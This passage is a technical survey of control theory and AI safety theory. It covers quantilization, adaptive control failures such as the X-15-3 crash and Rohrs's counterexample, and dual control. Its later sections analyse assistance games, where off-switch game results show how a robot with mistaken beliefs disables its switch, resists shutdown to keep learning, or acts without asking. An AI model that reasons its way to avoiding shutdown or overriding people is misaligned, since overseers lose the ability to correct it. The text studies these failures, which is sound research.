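With $q=0.01$, the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times what it would be if the agent copied people. The designer doesn't need to know which actions have this cost.

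Suppose an agent chooses a trading plan, and the plans people would propose have profits spread evenly from 0 to 100. One plan in 10,000 also crashes the market, which the proxy does not measure. The table gives the guaranteed value, $100 - 50q - \mathbb{E}_D[c]/q$.

| Fraction $q$ | If a crash costs 1,000 | If a crash costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying people) | 49.9 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 94 | −5 |
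| 0.01 | 89.5 | −900.5 |
| 0.001 | −0.05 | −9,900 |

The quantilizer does very well when a crash subtracts 1,000 from the value. When a crash would be catastrophic, limiting the risk to 100 times that of the trusted distribution is a poor guarantee unless that distribution is extremely safe. If a crash subtracts a million, even copying people has an expected value of −50, and no choice of $q$ guarantees a higher one.

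If the designer knows only that the hidden cost is nonnegative and has a limited average under $D$, no other rule has a better guarantee. If an agent makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $D$, the whole cost might fall on that action. An agent that takes an action people never take has no guarantee, because the limit on average cost under $D$ doesn't restrict the cost of that action. Quantilization is a maximin policy for a particular set of objectives, and it avoids the paralysis that wider sets cause because copying people has a bounded cost.

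The guarantee also assumes that the hidden term is never a benefit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if each action can have a hidden benefit of up to $b$, the guarantee falls by a further $b(1-q)/q$, which is $99b$ when $q$ is 0.01. In the average for $D$, small hidden benefits in the bottom 99% of actions could then offset a large hidden harm in the top 1%, but the quantilizer chooses only from the top 1%. If the hidden term has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

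Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and the agent that maximized this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agent on all three tasks. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Too little data may partly explain the pinball result, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded games is only about four games.

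### Long sequences of actions

An agent that quantilizes each action separately can lose the protection. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each of them 1% of the time, so they cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If each step is also in the top 1% by the proxy, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ takes all three every time, which multiplies the risk by $(1/q)^3$.

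Applying the rule once, to whole plans, restores the factor of 100 but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent trades, each with a profit spread evenly from 0 to 100. An agent that quantilizes every trade earns 99.5 per trade on average. An agent that picks from the best 1% of complete plans earns only about 58, which is 8 more than people earn, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 100 trades. If the proxy was right all along, the second agent gave up more than 40 per trade unnecessarily, which is what engineers call conservatism. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues had a similar drawback.

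If hidden costs add up over states and actions, the designer can compromise by requiring that the agent visit no state-action pair more than $1/q$ times as often as people do. The same derivation then bounds the total hidden cost. The limit on visits is linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the best policy. In the three-step example, the state would have to record how many of the steps the agent has already taken. The agent could then cause the disaster at most once in 10,000 attempts.

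### Whether objectives have a conservation law

How much performance quantilization gives up depends on $D$, $q$ and the task. None of the guarantees for uncertain rewards described so far involves a fixed total like the one in Bode's integral. The closest result follows from linearity. A policy's gain over a reference policy, averaged over a set of reward functions, equals its gain under their average. If the set contains the negative of each of its members, the average gain is zero, and every improvement under one reward is an equal loss under its negative. But this balance comes from the designer's choice of set, and evidence that favors one reward over its negative removes it. Evidence about what people want can't change Bode's integral, because the integral depends on the plant.

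Because of the integral, however, uncertainty about an objective can create a real conflict. Suppose a stable plant has an available bandwidth of 10 rad/s. The passengers may care about slow swaying, below 5 rad/s, or about faster shaking, between 5 and 10, and the designer doesn't know which. A controller can halve either one by roughly doubling the other, but it cannot reduce both. A designer who wants the best worst case can do no better than leave both unchanged. If the designer finds out which motion bothers the passengers, the conflict disappears, because the controller can reduce that motion and let the other grow, as the integral still requires.

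### Changing the objective of a robust controller

Robustness might also make it harder to adapt a controller to a new objective. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) studies this for agents that receive their task only after training. In its theory, the task is the matrix $Q$ that weights deviations in a linear-quadratic problem, the "unsafe" controller is LQR, and the "safe" one is an H∞ controller. The paper compares the Lipschitz constants of the mappings from $Q$ to each controller, meaning the most that each controller can change per unit of change in $Q$. A mapping with a higher constant is generally harder to learn from examples.

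They prove that the H∞ constant is at least

$$\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}$$

times the LQR constant, where $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how well the matrices line up. The proof requires a plant that is stable by a wide margin and matrices that are symmetric and commute. The factor can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the H∞ controller is more sensitive.

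The one-state case, $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t + w_t$ with $0<a<1$, can be solved by hand. If the weight on $x^2$ is $q$ and the weight on $u^2$ is 1, a gain $k$ between 0 and $a$ amplifies the energy of the worst disturbance by $(q+k^2)/(1-a+k)^2$. The best gain is $q/(1-a)$ until this reaches $a$, and stays at $a$ for all larger $q$. When $a=0.1$, the H∞ gain changes by up to 1.11 per unit of $q$, and the LQR gain by up to 0.10. The ratio of these maximum rates is 11, while the theorem guarantees only 1.7. When $a=0.25$, the ratio is 5 and the theorem guarantees only 0.67. The H∞ gain is therefore more sensitive to $q$ than the LQR gain even when the guaranteed ratio is below 1 and the theorem is too weak to show this. This agrees with the numerical estimates of Slutzky and colleagues for larger systems.

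A controller whose gain changes steeply with $q$ in places can still tolerate errors in the objective. With $a=0.1$, the H∞ gain stops changing once $q$ exceeds 0.09, so over most of the range it is less sensitive than LQR. Even on the steep part, a designer who believes that $q$ is 0.05 when it is really 0.1 chooses a gain 44% too low, but the worst-case cost rises by only 2.6%. The theorem concerns how hard it is to learn the right controller for each known objective, not the loss from pursuing a wrong one.

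Slutzky and colleagues measured learning directly by training agents to imitate a teacher that either followed safety requirements or ignored them, then giving the agents new tasks. The figures show how far the agents' behavior was from the teacher's, in units that differ between settings.

| Setting | Safe teacher, training tasks | Safe teacher, new tasks | Unsafe teacher, training tasks | Unsafe teacher, new tasks |
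|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | 2.2 | 4,018 | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model doing customer-records tasks | 16.5 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In every setting, the agents copied both teachers about equally well in training but copied the safe one much less well on new tasks. The language model had only a billion parameters and learned purely by imitation, so a larger model, or one that learns from the results of its own actions, might do better. In the customer-records setting, safe behavior meant, for example, warning the user about an invalid email address. The H∞ theorem does not cover such requirements, so this result supports the general claim that safe behavior is harder to transfer but adds little to what is known about robust controllers.

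## Controllers that learn while they act

A fixed robust design keeps giving up performance to guard against uncertainty that a few minutes of operation might remove. The main alternative is adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own gains in response to the errors it measures. At each moment it applies the current gains as if they were correct, which is another case of certainty equivalence.

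### The X-15-3

The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at peak altitude, so no single gain worked for the whole flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

The X-15's adaptive controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate the pilot had asked for, and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the loop oscillated slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered it if the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The designers therefore did not need an accurate aerodynamic model. Over 65 flights, the aircraft responded in nearly the same way wherever the air was dense enough for its control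 surfaces to work. But oscillation was an imperfect sign of whether the gain was too high. The pilot's own commands could trigger a reduction at a bad moment, and at other times the gain passed the point of instability and the aircraft's motions grew.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the accident to the motor of an experiment on the wingtip. The motor began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and the nose drifted to the right, while ground control kept telling Adams that he was on course. He probably also mistook which of two modes a display was in. He reported a spin, came out of it, and entered an inverted dive. The MH-96 then began to swing the control surfaces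 back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds later the aircraft started to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that this oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took direct control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. But the oscillation started 36 seconds after he first reported the spin, so it does not explain the spin. Barshi and colleagues also blame managers for not requiring tests of the experimental equipment, and ground control for not aborting the flight. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise emphasize the combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures.

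In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the peak, and went into a spinning dive in which the adaptive gains oscillated. The MH-96 adjusted its gains, but not adequately for such a sudden change.

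A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same simulated fault, and Dydek and colleagues concluded that it would have flown every X-15 flight safely. The simulation can't support so strong a claim, because they chose the 80% loss themselves and designed the new controller for losses of this kind. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

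### An adaptive controller with a proof

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. During the 1970s theorists developed adaptive controllers that did. A simple one controls the plant

$$\dot y = -ay + bu$$

where the designer knows that $b$ is positive but does not know $a$ or $b$. The designer wants the output $y$ to follow a reference model, $\dot y_M = -3y_M + 3r$, which describes how an ideal plant would respond to the setpoint $r$. The controller has two adjustable gains, and repeats three steps continuously:

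1. It measures the error $e = y - y_M$.
2. It changes each gain at a rate equal to minus the error times the signal which that gain multiplies: $\dot k_r = -e\,r$ and $\dot k_y = -e\,y$.
3. It applies $u = k_r r + k_y y$ with the current gains.

If the output is too high while the setpoint is positive, for example, the second step lowers $k_r$.

Suppose that $a$ is really 1 and $b$ is really 2. The ideal gains are then $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$, which make the plant identical to the reference model. To prove stability, add half the squared error to the squared distance of the gains from their ideal values:

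$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + (k_r-1.5)^2 + (k_y+1)^2$$

Differentiating $V$ and substituting the update rule cancels every term with an unknown gain, leaving $\dot V = -3e^2$. So $V$ never increases, the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded setpoint the error goes to zero. Similar proofs work for other values of $a$ and $b$.

By the end of the decade, theorists had such proofs for much larger classes of plants. All the proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which is 1 for this plant and higher for plants that respond more sluggishly to fast commands.

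### Rohrs's counterexample

Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. They presented the results in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) and published a journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). Their real plant was

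$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u$$

The first factor is the plant from the proof, with $a=1$ and $b=2$. The second is a fast, well-damped response that the designer left out. Leaving it out would be reasonable for a controller with fixed gains, because its transients die away 15 times faster than those of the first factor. The real loop is stable for any fixed $k_y$ between −17.0 and 0.5, so the ideal gain of −1 could grow 17-fold before the loop became unstable.

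The adaptive controller, starting from gains close to these ideal values, went unstable in four of these five simulations:

| Setpoint | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable within 20 time units |
| $0.3 + 2\sin 8t$ | none | no instability in 20 time units |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable within 72 |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | unstable within 560 |
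| 0 | 3 | unstable within 1,120 |

Two mechanisms are at work. The first depends on phase and explains the first and third rows. The real plant can't follow the reference model at a frequency of 16.1, so the error and the signals that the gains multiply both contain a sine wave of that frequency. The product of two such waves usually has a nonzero average, which the update rule adds up over time. The gains climb steadily, and the controller sends the plant a sine wave whose amplitude grows in proportion to time. This wave would reduce the error on the assumed plant, which never lags by more than 90°, but the real loop lags by 180° at this frequency, so the wave adds to the error. In the first simulation, the loop became violently unstable while the gains were still well inside the range that would be safe if they were held constant.

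The other mechanism is slow drift, which needs no special frequency. In the last row of the table, the setpoint is zero, so the error equals the measured output and the update rule becomes $\dot k_y = -y^2$. This is never positive, so $k_y$ can only fall. For a given gain, the output settles at

$$y = \frac{3}{1-2k_y}$$

which shrinks as $k_y$ becomes more negative but never reaches zero. On the assumed plant, the drift would be harmless, because that plant is stable however negative $k_y$ becomes. On the real one, solving these two equations from the starting value of −0.65 shows $k_y$ passing −17 after about 800 time units. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.3 would take about 80,000 time units to have the same effect. A short test would show a controller that was working well.

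Safonov and Fan describe the standard adaptive algorithms of the time as having "vanishingly small robustness". In an April 1983 version of their paper, which corrected errors in the 1982 simulations, Rohrs and colleagues wrote that engineers could not consider these algorithms serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted that engineers might use the algorithms with a safeguard, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

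### Repairs

Rohrs and colleagues found the same weaknesses in every type of algorithm they studied, including a self-tuning regulator that Karl Johan Åström had helped develop. Åström replied in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, arguing that the main fault was the constant setpoint, which provides too little information to determine two gains.

In the example, with a constant setpoint, the output settles at the right value whenever $k_r + k_y = \tfrac12$. The ideal gains satisfy this equation, but so do $k_r = 20.5$ and $k_y = -20$, which would make the real plant unstable. Nothing in the measurements keeps the gains near the safe values, so a small disturbance can move them along this line toward unstable ones. A sine wave in the setpoint provides enough information to determine both gains. Engineers call such an input persistently exciting. Åström added that the sine wave's frequency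 must be low enough to avoid the unmodeled dynamics, and its amplitude large enough to outweigh disturbances.

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation helps but warned against treating it as a cure-all. The sine wave that destabilized their first simulation was exciting by the usual measure. Even with a suitable input, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small model error. If the setpoint does not vary enough by itself, the controller has to either disturb the plant on purpose or stop adapting until better data arrive. Åström summed up the second option as "don't fit a model to bad data."

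A simple way to stop the drift is to add a dead zone, so that the controller leaves its gains unchanged whenever the error is below a threshold. With the constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 halts the drift at $k_y = -2.5$, well inside the safe range, though an error of 0.5 remains. A threshold of 0.05 would not halt it until $k_y = -29.5$, long after the loop had become unstable. So to choose the threshold, the designer needs to know something about both the disturbance and the dynamics missing from the model.

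Projection limits the gains themselves. If the designer restricts $k_y$ to values between −10 and 0, it can't drift to −17. This alone does not prove stability, since gains that keep moving inside a safe range can still destabilize a loop, as they did in the first simulation. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure. LQR's margins also depend on the plant being linear and its whole state being measurable.

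A history by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists such repairs, which keep every signal bounded when the disturbances are bounded. Later work added guaranteed robustness margins, and industry now uses adaptive control widely. But the designer again has to supply a bound on the disturbance, the gains or the missing dynamics. In practice, the designer uses robust analysis to set limits, and the controller learns within them.

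### Steering and probing

The controllers described so far learn only from what happens during normal operation. Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action can both move the plant and reveal how the plant responds. A dual controller plans for both effects.

A control has a dual effect if it can change how uncertain later estimates will be. In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse proved that, for a linear plant with quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control has no dual effect. LQG meets this condition because its commands don't affect the estimation error. The condition fails if the actuator's gain is unknown, because a large command then reveals more about the gain than a small one, and a zero command reveals nothing.

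Suppose an engineer does not know which way round a motor is wired. The position moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t + w_t$$

where $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and each disturbance $w_t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The position starts at zero, there are two steps, and the cost is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. A certainty-equivalent controller uses the average value of $b$, which is zero, and concludes that commands have no effect. It does nothing, learns nothing, and has an expected cost of 1. A worst-case design that ignores the chance to learn does nothing either, because any command might push the wrong way.

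Now suppose the controller sends a command of size $u$ between 0 and 1 in the first step. If $b=1$, the next position lies between $u-1$ and $u+1$. If $b=-1$, it lies between $-u-1$ and $1-u$. A position that falls in only one of these ranges reveals the wiring, which happens with probability $u$. The controller can then cancel $x_1$ completely in the second step. If the position falls in both ranges, the two possibilities remain equally likely and the controller does nothing. The expected cost is

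$$\underbrace{u^2 + \tfrac13}_{\text{first step}} + \underbrace{\tfrac13 + \tfrac13(1-u)^3}_{\text{second step}}$$

| First command $u$ | Chance of learning the wiring | First-step cost | Second-step cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 0.27 | 27% | 0.405 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.333 | 0.333 | 1.667 |

The best command is $2-\sqrt3$, or about 0.27. It pushes the position away from its target and adds 0.07 to the cost of the first step, but it lowers the cost of the second by 0.20. A probe large enough to settle the question for certain would add far more to the first step's cost than the answer would save in the second. With more steps to come, a larger probe would be worthwhile because the controller could use the answer for longer.

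Exact dual control is rarely practical, because the controller has to plan for everything it might learn. *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2024) studies one of the simplest cases, a position $q$ that changes at a rate of $aq + u$ plus random noise, where $u$ is the controller's command and only $a$ is unknown. The precision of the evidence about $a$ depends on the running total of $q^2$, so a controller that holds the position close to zero learns very little. Even in this case, the best command depends on the position, the time and two running totals, and finding it requires solving a differential equation in four variables. Carruth and colleagues solved the equation numerically but had to assume, without proof, that it has a well-behaved solution.

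They also combined learning with a worst-case guarantee. A designer who knows only that $a$ lies in some range chooses the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret, measured against an opponent who knows $a$. This strategy is also the optimal learning strategy for one particular prior, which puts all its weight on a finite number of values of $a$. It therefore stops guarding against values of $a$ that the measurements have made implausible, which avoids the main drawback of a fixed robust design.

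### Evidence from outside the model

All of these methods reduce uncertainty among the possibilities the designer allowed for. When the truth lies outside them, learning can amplify the effect of what the designer left out. In Rohrs's simulation, the system would have stayed stable indefinitely with the gain fixed at −1, despite both the disturbance and the dynamics missing from the model. But the update rule adjusted the gain in response to the disturbance, as if the gain were wrong, until the missing dynamics made the system unstable.

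A dual controller can make a similar mistake in a single step. Suppose the motor is wired normally and the controller sends its best probe, 0.27, but a gust of −1.5 arrives, which the model treats as impossible. The position becomes −1.23. According to the model, a normally wired motor can't end up below −0.73 after this probe, so the controller concludes with certainty that the wiring is reversed. Its next command, meant to cancel the deviation, doubles it to −2.46 before any further disturbance. The controller that did nothing would have stayed at −1.5.

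The designer can prevent this by giving large gusts a small probability, so that one surprising reading changes the odds without settling the question. The controller then learns more slowly from ordinary readings too, and the designer still has to decide in advance how large and frequent the gusts might be.

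## Agents that learn the objective from a person

The adaptive controllers of the previous section were given an objective and learned how the plant responded. In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain of the objective and learns about it from a person who knows it. Unlike the plant, the person cares what the robot learns and can act to influence it.

### A reward that only one player knows

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines the game formally. A person and a robot share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ is the person's goal. Both players know how likely each goal was at the start, but only the person knows the actual one. At each step the person acts first. The robot sees the action, updates its beliefs about $\theta$, and then acts. Together they try to maximize the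 expected discounted total of the shared reward.

The game has a dual effect in Feldbaum's sense, because the robot's actions change what the person reveals. Suppose the household that wants either 18 °C or 22 °C touches the dial only when the temperature is more than two degrees off. If the robot holds the house at 21 °C, a household that wants 18 °C turns the dial and one that wants 22 °C leaves it alone, so the robot learns which temperature the household wants. At 20 °C, the setting with the best worst case, the household leaves the dial alone whichever temperature it wants, so the robot learns nothing.

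The comparison with dual control is incomplete because the person plans too. A household that understood the controller would turn the dial even at 20 °C, to avoid spending the winter at the wrong temperature. So the person's best policy depends on the robot's current beliefs, and how the robot should interpret an action depends on the person's whole policy.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, but it does not know $U$. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

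Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average value is $6 - 4 = 2$. If it first defers to the person, who knows which case holds and can switch it off, the good action goes ahead and the bad one is stopped, so the average is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. A robot whose only objective is the person's welfare therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

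The same holds for any distribution of $U$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the robot's better alternative. Because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, its average is at least as high as the value of either alternative. The inequality is strict if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

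The argument needs the person's decision to depend on $U$. If the switch goes off at random half the time, like a power cut, waiting yields only 1, and the robot does better to disable it. The argument also relies on several other assumptions:

- The person always makes the right choice.
- The robot's beliefs about $U$ and about the person are correct.
- The person knows everything relevant that the robot knows.
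- Waiting costs nothing.
- The robot has no other way to learn about $U$.

A robot with mistaken beliefs may still defer, but the inequality no longer shows that deferring benefits anyone.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$. Deferring then yields

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 10\,\varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon,$$

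so the robot does better to act on its own once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.4. If the action is good with probability $p$ instead of 0.6, acting yields $20p-10$ and deferring yields $10p - 10\varepsilon$. Deferring wins when $\varepsilon < 1-p$, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure will override anybody who errs more than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Their own model of error is milder than a fixed $\varepsilon$, because people in it seldom get important decisions wrong. If the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring is

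$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, so its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's decisions depend on $U$. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the robot's expected loss if those overrulings were random.

A designer might make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the added uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

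### A robot with the wrong model

Suppose a programming error leaves the value −10 out of the robot's beliefs, so it is certain that the action is worth +10. If it expects people to err 1% of the time, it values deferring at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it disables the switch. With the correct beliefs, deferring is worth 5.9 and acting is worth 2. The person can't correct the robot by reaching for the switch, because the robot takes this for one of the 1% of mistakes. A wrong model of the person can lead to the same failure. A robot that has the right beliefs about $U$ but thinks people err 45% of the time values deferring at 1.5, which is less than 2, so it acts.

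*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case of this kind. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it believe that the risky path is worth $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky path, so it takes that path whatever the person tells it. When $\theta$ is 1, the person gets −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the robot can add in the other cases.

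Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, since no value of $\theta$ gives the faulty robot a reason to stop. Hard-coding obedience helps because the person can then order the safe path followed by a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where the command applies if there is a way around it.

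Carey tried to remove that incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot without the fault shuts down, so it achieves nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have expected, the outcome depends on minor side effects. The robot leaves the switch alone if avoiding shutdown has a small downside, but avoids shutdown if doing so brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the shutdown hardware.

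Checking the robot's predictions is not enough either. In another of Carey's examples, the robot watches a person for a while and takes over only if it has predicted the person's choices accurately. But its model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts the person perfectly, takes over, and performs the worse one from then on. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports a related result for robots that follow orders. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot keeps taking worse actions with positive probability indefinitely.

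Rohrs's adaptive controller reacted to a disturbance as if its gains were wrong, and these robots similarly attribute their disagreement with the person to the wrong cause. In both cases the model doesn't include the true cause, so more data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem.

Beyond this likeness, the two systems differ in three ways. Rohrs's controller went wrong through learning, whereas Carey's robot is wrong from its first move. An unstable loop shows up in the output that the controller measures, but the faulty robot's expected score is 54 while the person gets −50. Most importantly, an adaptive controller does nothing to stop engineers from switching to a backup, while Carey's robot compares being switched off with its other options and may plan to avoid it.

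Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but does not build one.

Others have seen disobedience as an advantage in some cases, since a robot that ignores a mistaken order can serve the person better. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable. Within the model, that depends on whether the robot's beliefs are right, and when people use an off switch, it is usually because they doubt those beliefs.

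### When the robot has learned enough

Even a robot with no bugs gains less from deferring to a person as it learns the objective. In the example, a perfectly informed person improves the robot's result by $10(1-p)$, which is 4 when the robot is 60% sure and 0.01 when it is 99.9% sure. By then, a tiny delay or risk of human error is reason enough not to ask.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has made a stronger version of this objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out in steps. Suppose a robot has three candidate objectives and starts to pursue one. It sees people heading for the off switch, concludes that this candidate is wrong, and considers the other two equally likely. A policy designed for either of those two scores 100 on that one and 0 on the other, while an even compromise scores 50 on both. If people would achieve 60 by themselves after shutting the robot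 down, it prefers to be shut down.

But the robot could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it is 95% sure which candidate is right, and then pursue that one for an expected score of 95. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted in their original paper that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

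Making the robot believe that it can't learn any more about the objective would not restore deference. The robot defers only because it expects people to choose actions that score well on the true objective, and if they do, their choices are evidence about that objective. If no evidence could ever distinguish the candidate objectives, the robot would act on their average.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the resistance does no harm if the true objective is among the candidates and the robot learns correctly, because a score of 95 really is better for people than 60 in that case. The objection then depends on misspecification, as Carey's does. Russell and Yudkowsky came close to this point in an exchange reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that specifying how to learn human values is real progress over specifying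 the values, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing one root. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he answered that if the rule converges on the wrong objective, the robot will pursue it and won't let anybody switch it off.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can write a good enough learning rule. If someone can, the off switch matters less. If not, uncertainty about the objective keeps the off switch working only for a while, and nobody knows in advance how long.

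The off-switch game hides this problem because the person can reveal what they want only by deciding whether to switch the robot off. Outside the game, a robot can learn what people want by watching them, without having to obey them. The value of information gives it a reason to keep learning from them, but not necessarily to leave them in control.

### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

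*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In its main example, an assistant has code that deletes files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

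| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average in that row is −1, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So the assistant should sometimes run code without asking, even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

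It might seem that informing the person better would make the assistant ask more often. Garber and colleagues give a variant in which the opposite happens. There are now three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, all equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. The average payoff then rises to 4/3, because the person can infer from being asked that the code is type B, and a person who can tell 1.0 from 1.1 can use that information.

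One remedy is for the assistant to tell the person what it knows. In the first example, if the assistant reports the type of code, the person can choose correctly in all four cases and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. But limited communication can lead to less deference than no communication, and communication is limited when the assistant observes far more than a person can absorb.

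In these examples, the robot benefits the person by acting without asking. This behavior still makes oversight harder, because a robot that bypasses the person is not necessarily faulty. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game is sure to shut down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

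### Learning to play the game

Assistance games, like dual control problems, usually can't be solved exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero in 2025 as a method for solving them at a larger scale. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that perform well in experiments but have no proof that they play optimally.

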